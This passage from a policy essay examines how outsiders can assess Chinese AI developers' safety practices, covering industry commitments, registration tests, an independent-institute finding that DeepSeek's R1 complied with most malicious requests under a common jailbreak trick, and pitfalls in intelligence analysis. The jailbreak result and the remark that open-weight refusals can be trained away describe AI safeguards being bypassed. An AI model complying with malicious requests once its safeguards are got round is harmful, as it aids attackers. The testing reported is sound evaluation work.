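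In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed a separate set of commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and systems, and be more open about risks. The list of signatories is public, but outsiders generally can't see how many people at each company do the testing or whether the company has ever delayed a release.

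Chinese law requires some precautions, including strict registration tests for public chatbots. These tests focus on what a model says, including whether it gives politically forbidden answers. A model could pass them and still help someone attack a computer network.

Independent tests give firmer evidence. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's revised R1 paper, published in *Nature* that same month, rated the model's safety as moderate and similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two results can be consistent, because a model can refuse most direct requests and still comply when testers use the trick. CAISI's result is more relevant to misuse, since people who want to cause harm will use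 the trick. But it is more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released several models since.

Precautions taken before release matter most for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied. But foreign governments can also test such a model without asking permission, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3.

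The China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, rather than a new agency with its own large staff. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment concluded in June 2025 that its main role at that point was to represent China in international discussions.

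The association's members can do serious technical work. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the association has no publicly known power to make Moonshot or Alibaba submit a model for testing. Foreign officials should probably contact the association to discuss safety research, but they would need to go to the company or its regulator to get a release delayed.

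### The same map for negotiators

Policymakers need many of the same facts for restrictions as for diplomacy. The Senate committee wants the same assessment completed before the United States issues an AI export licence or joins an AI agreement with a foreign government.

If the United States and China agreed to tell each other about dangerous incidents in training, American negotiators would need to know which companies train the largest models, who can speak for each, and which ministry could punish a company that failed to report. They would have to convince Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek and Wu Yongming at Alibaba, who runs both the company and its Qwen laboratory. An agreement to limit very large training runs would also require a list of the sites capable of them, which officials enforcing chip controls want too.

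In one precedent, American satellites counted Soviet missiles for military planners and, from 1972, also checked compliance with arms control treaties. In those treaties, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

Public evidence, such as a commercial satellite image, has an advantage in such talks because a US negotiator can show it to a Chinese counterpart without exposing secret intelligence methods. Showing a classified intercept would reveal how the United States got it.

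The two uses can also conflict. Z.ai was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, and eight months later the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. Even if the listing was justified, other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that cooperating on safety earns no goodwill, and become less willing to show foreigners their test results.

### Mirrors, worst cases and closed doors

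Critics of this kind of analysis worry about mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. An American who finds that idea sensible may expect Beijing to have the same idea. Chan, who thinks Chinese policymakers mainly want useful AI across the economy, would call that a misreading.

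The usual remedy is to require Chinese evidence, such as budgets, orders and appointments, before attributing a plan to Beijing. This helps, but analysts can overcorrect. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, expects export controls to push Chinese engineers towards unfamiliar methods. An analyst who looked only for such methods would have missed how closely R1 resembled OpenAI's approach.

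Kuiken also assumes the worst. He said in May 2025 that he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times", according to The Washington Times. This approach has some merit because a surprise could do serious harm, and R1's release had just shown that Americans could underestimate Chinese developers.

No evidence could change an assumption that China's AI is strong if analysts take a weak model to mean that the company is hiding a better one. In the late 1950s, American forecasts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. By September 1961, after examining satellite photographs, intelligence agencies estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had meanwhile expanded its own missile force, partly in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist.

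It is better to keep the estimate separate from the decision. A government may sensibly prepare for an event with a 5 percent chance of happening, but its analysts should still say 5 percent. Political pressure makes this hard. The U.S. Congress has ordered annual surveys of intelligence staff on whether they see bias or politicisation in their agencies' work. The surveys might show where the pressure is worst, but they won't stop bias or politicisation.

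The last objection is that sources close once people start watching them. In 2023 the Chinese academic database CNKI cut off some foreign subscribers, and the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies had helped persuade Beijing to restrict foreign access to data. A study that names a useful website may therefore lead to later researchers losing access to it. Washington could close sources too. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) approved a bill that would enforce limits on the public release of images that could harm national security by satellite companies under government contract. Depending on how officials define harm, the independent groups that measure Chinese data centres could lose some of their best images.

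Analysts can reduce the damage by saving copies, using several sources for each claim and leaving out details that readers don't need. Closing some sources would also hurt Chinese companies. Z.ai and MiniMax have to publish accounts to sell shares in Hong Kong, and laboratories that want foreign customers have to tell them what their models can do.

Commercial secrecy may be the bigger problem. Outside testers cannot run Qwen4-Max on their own chips because Alibaba has not released the model's weights.
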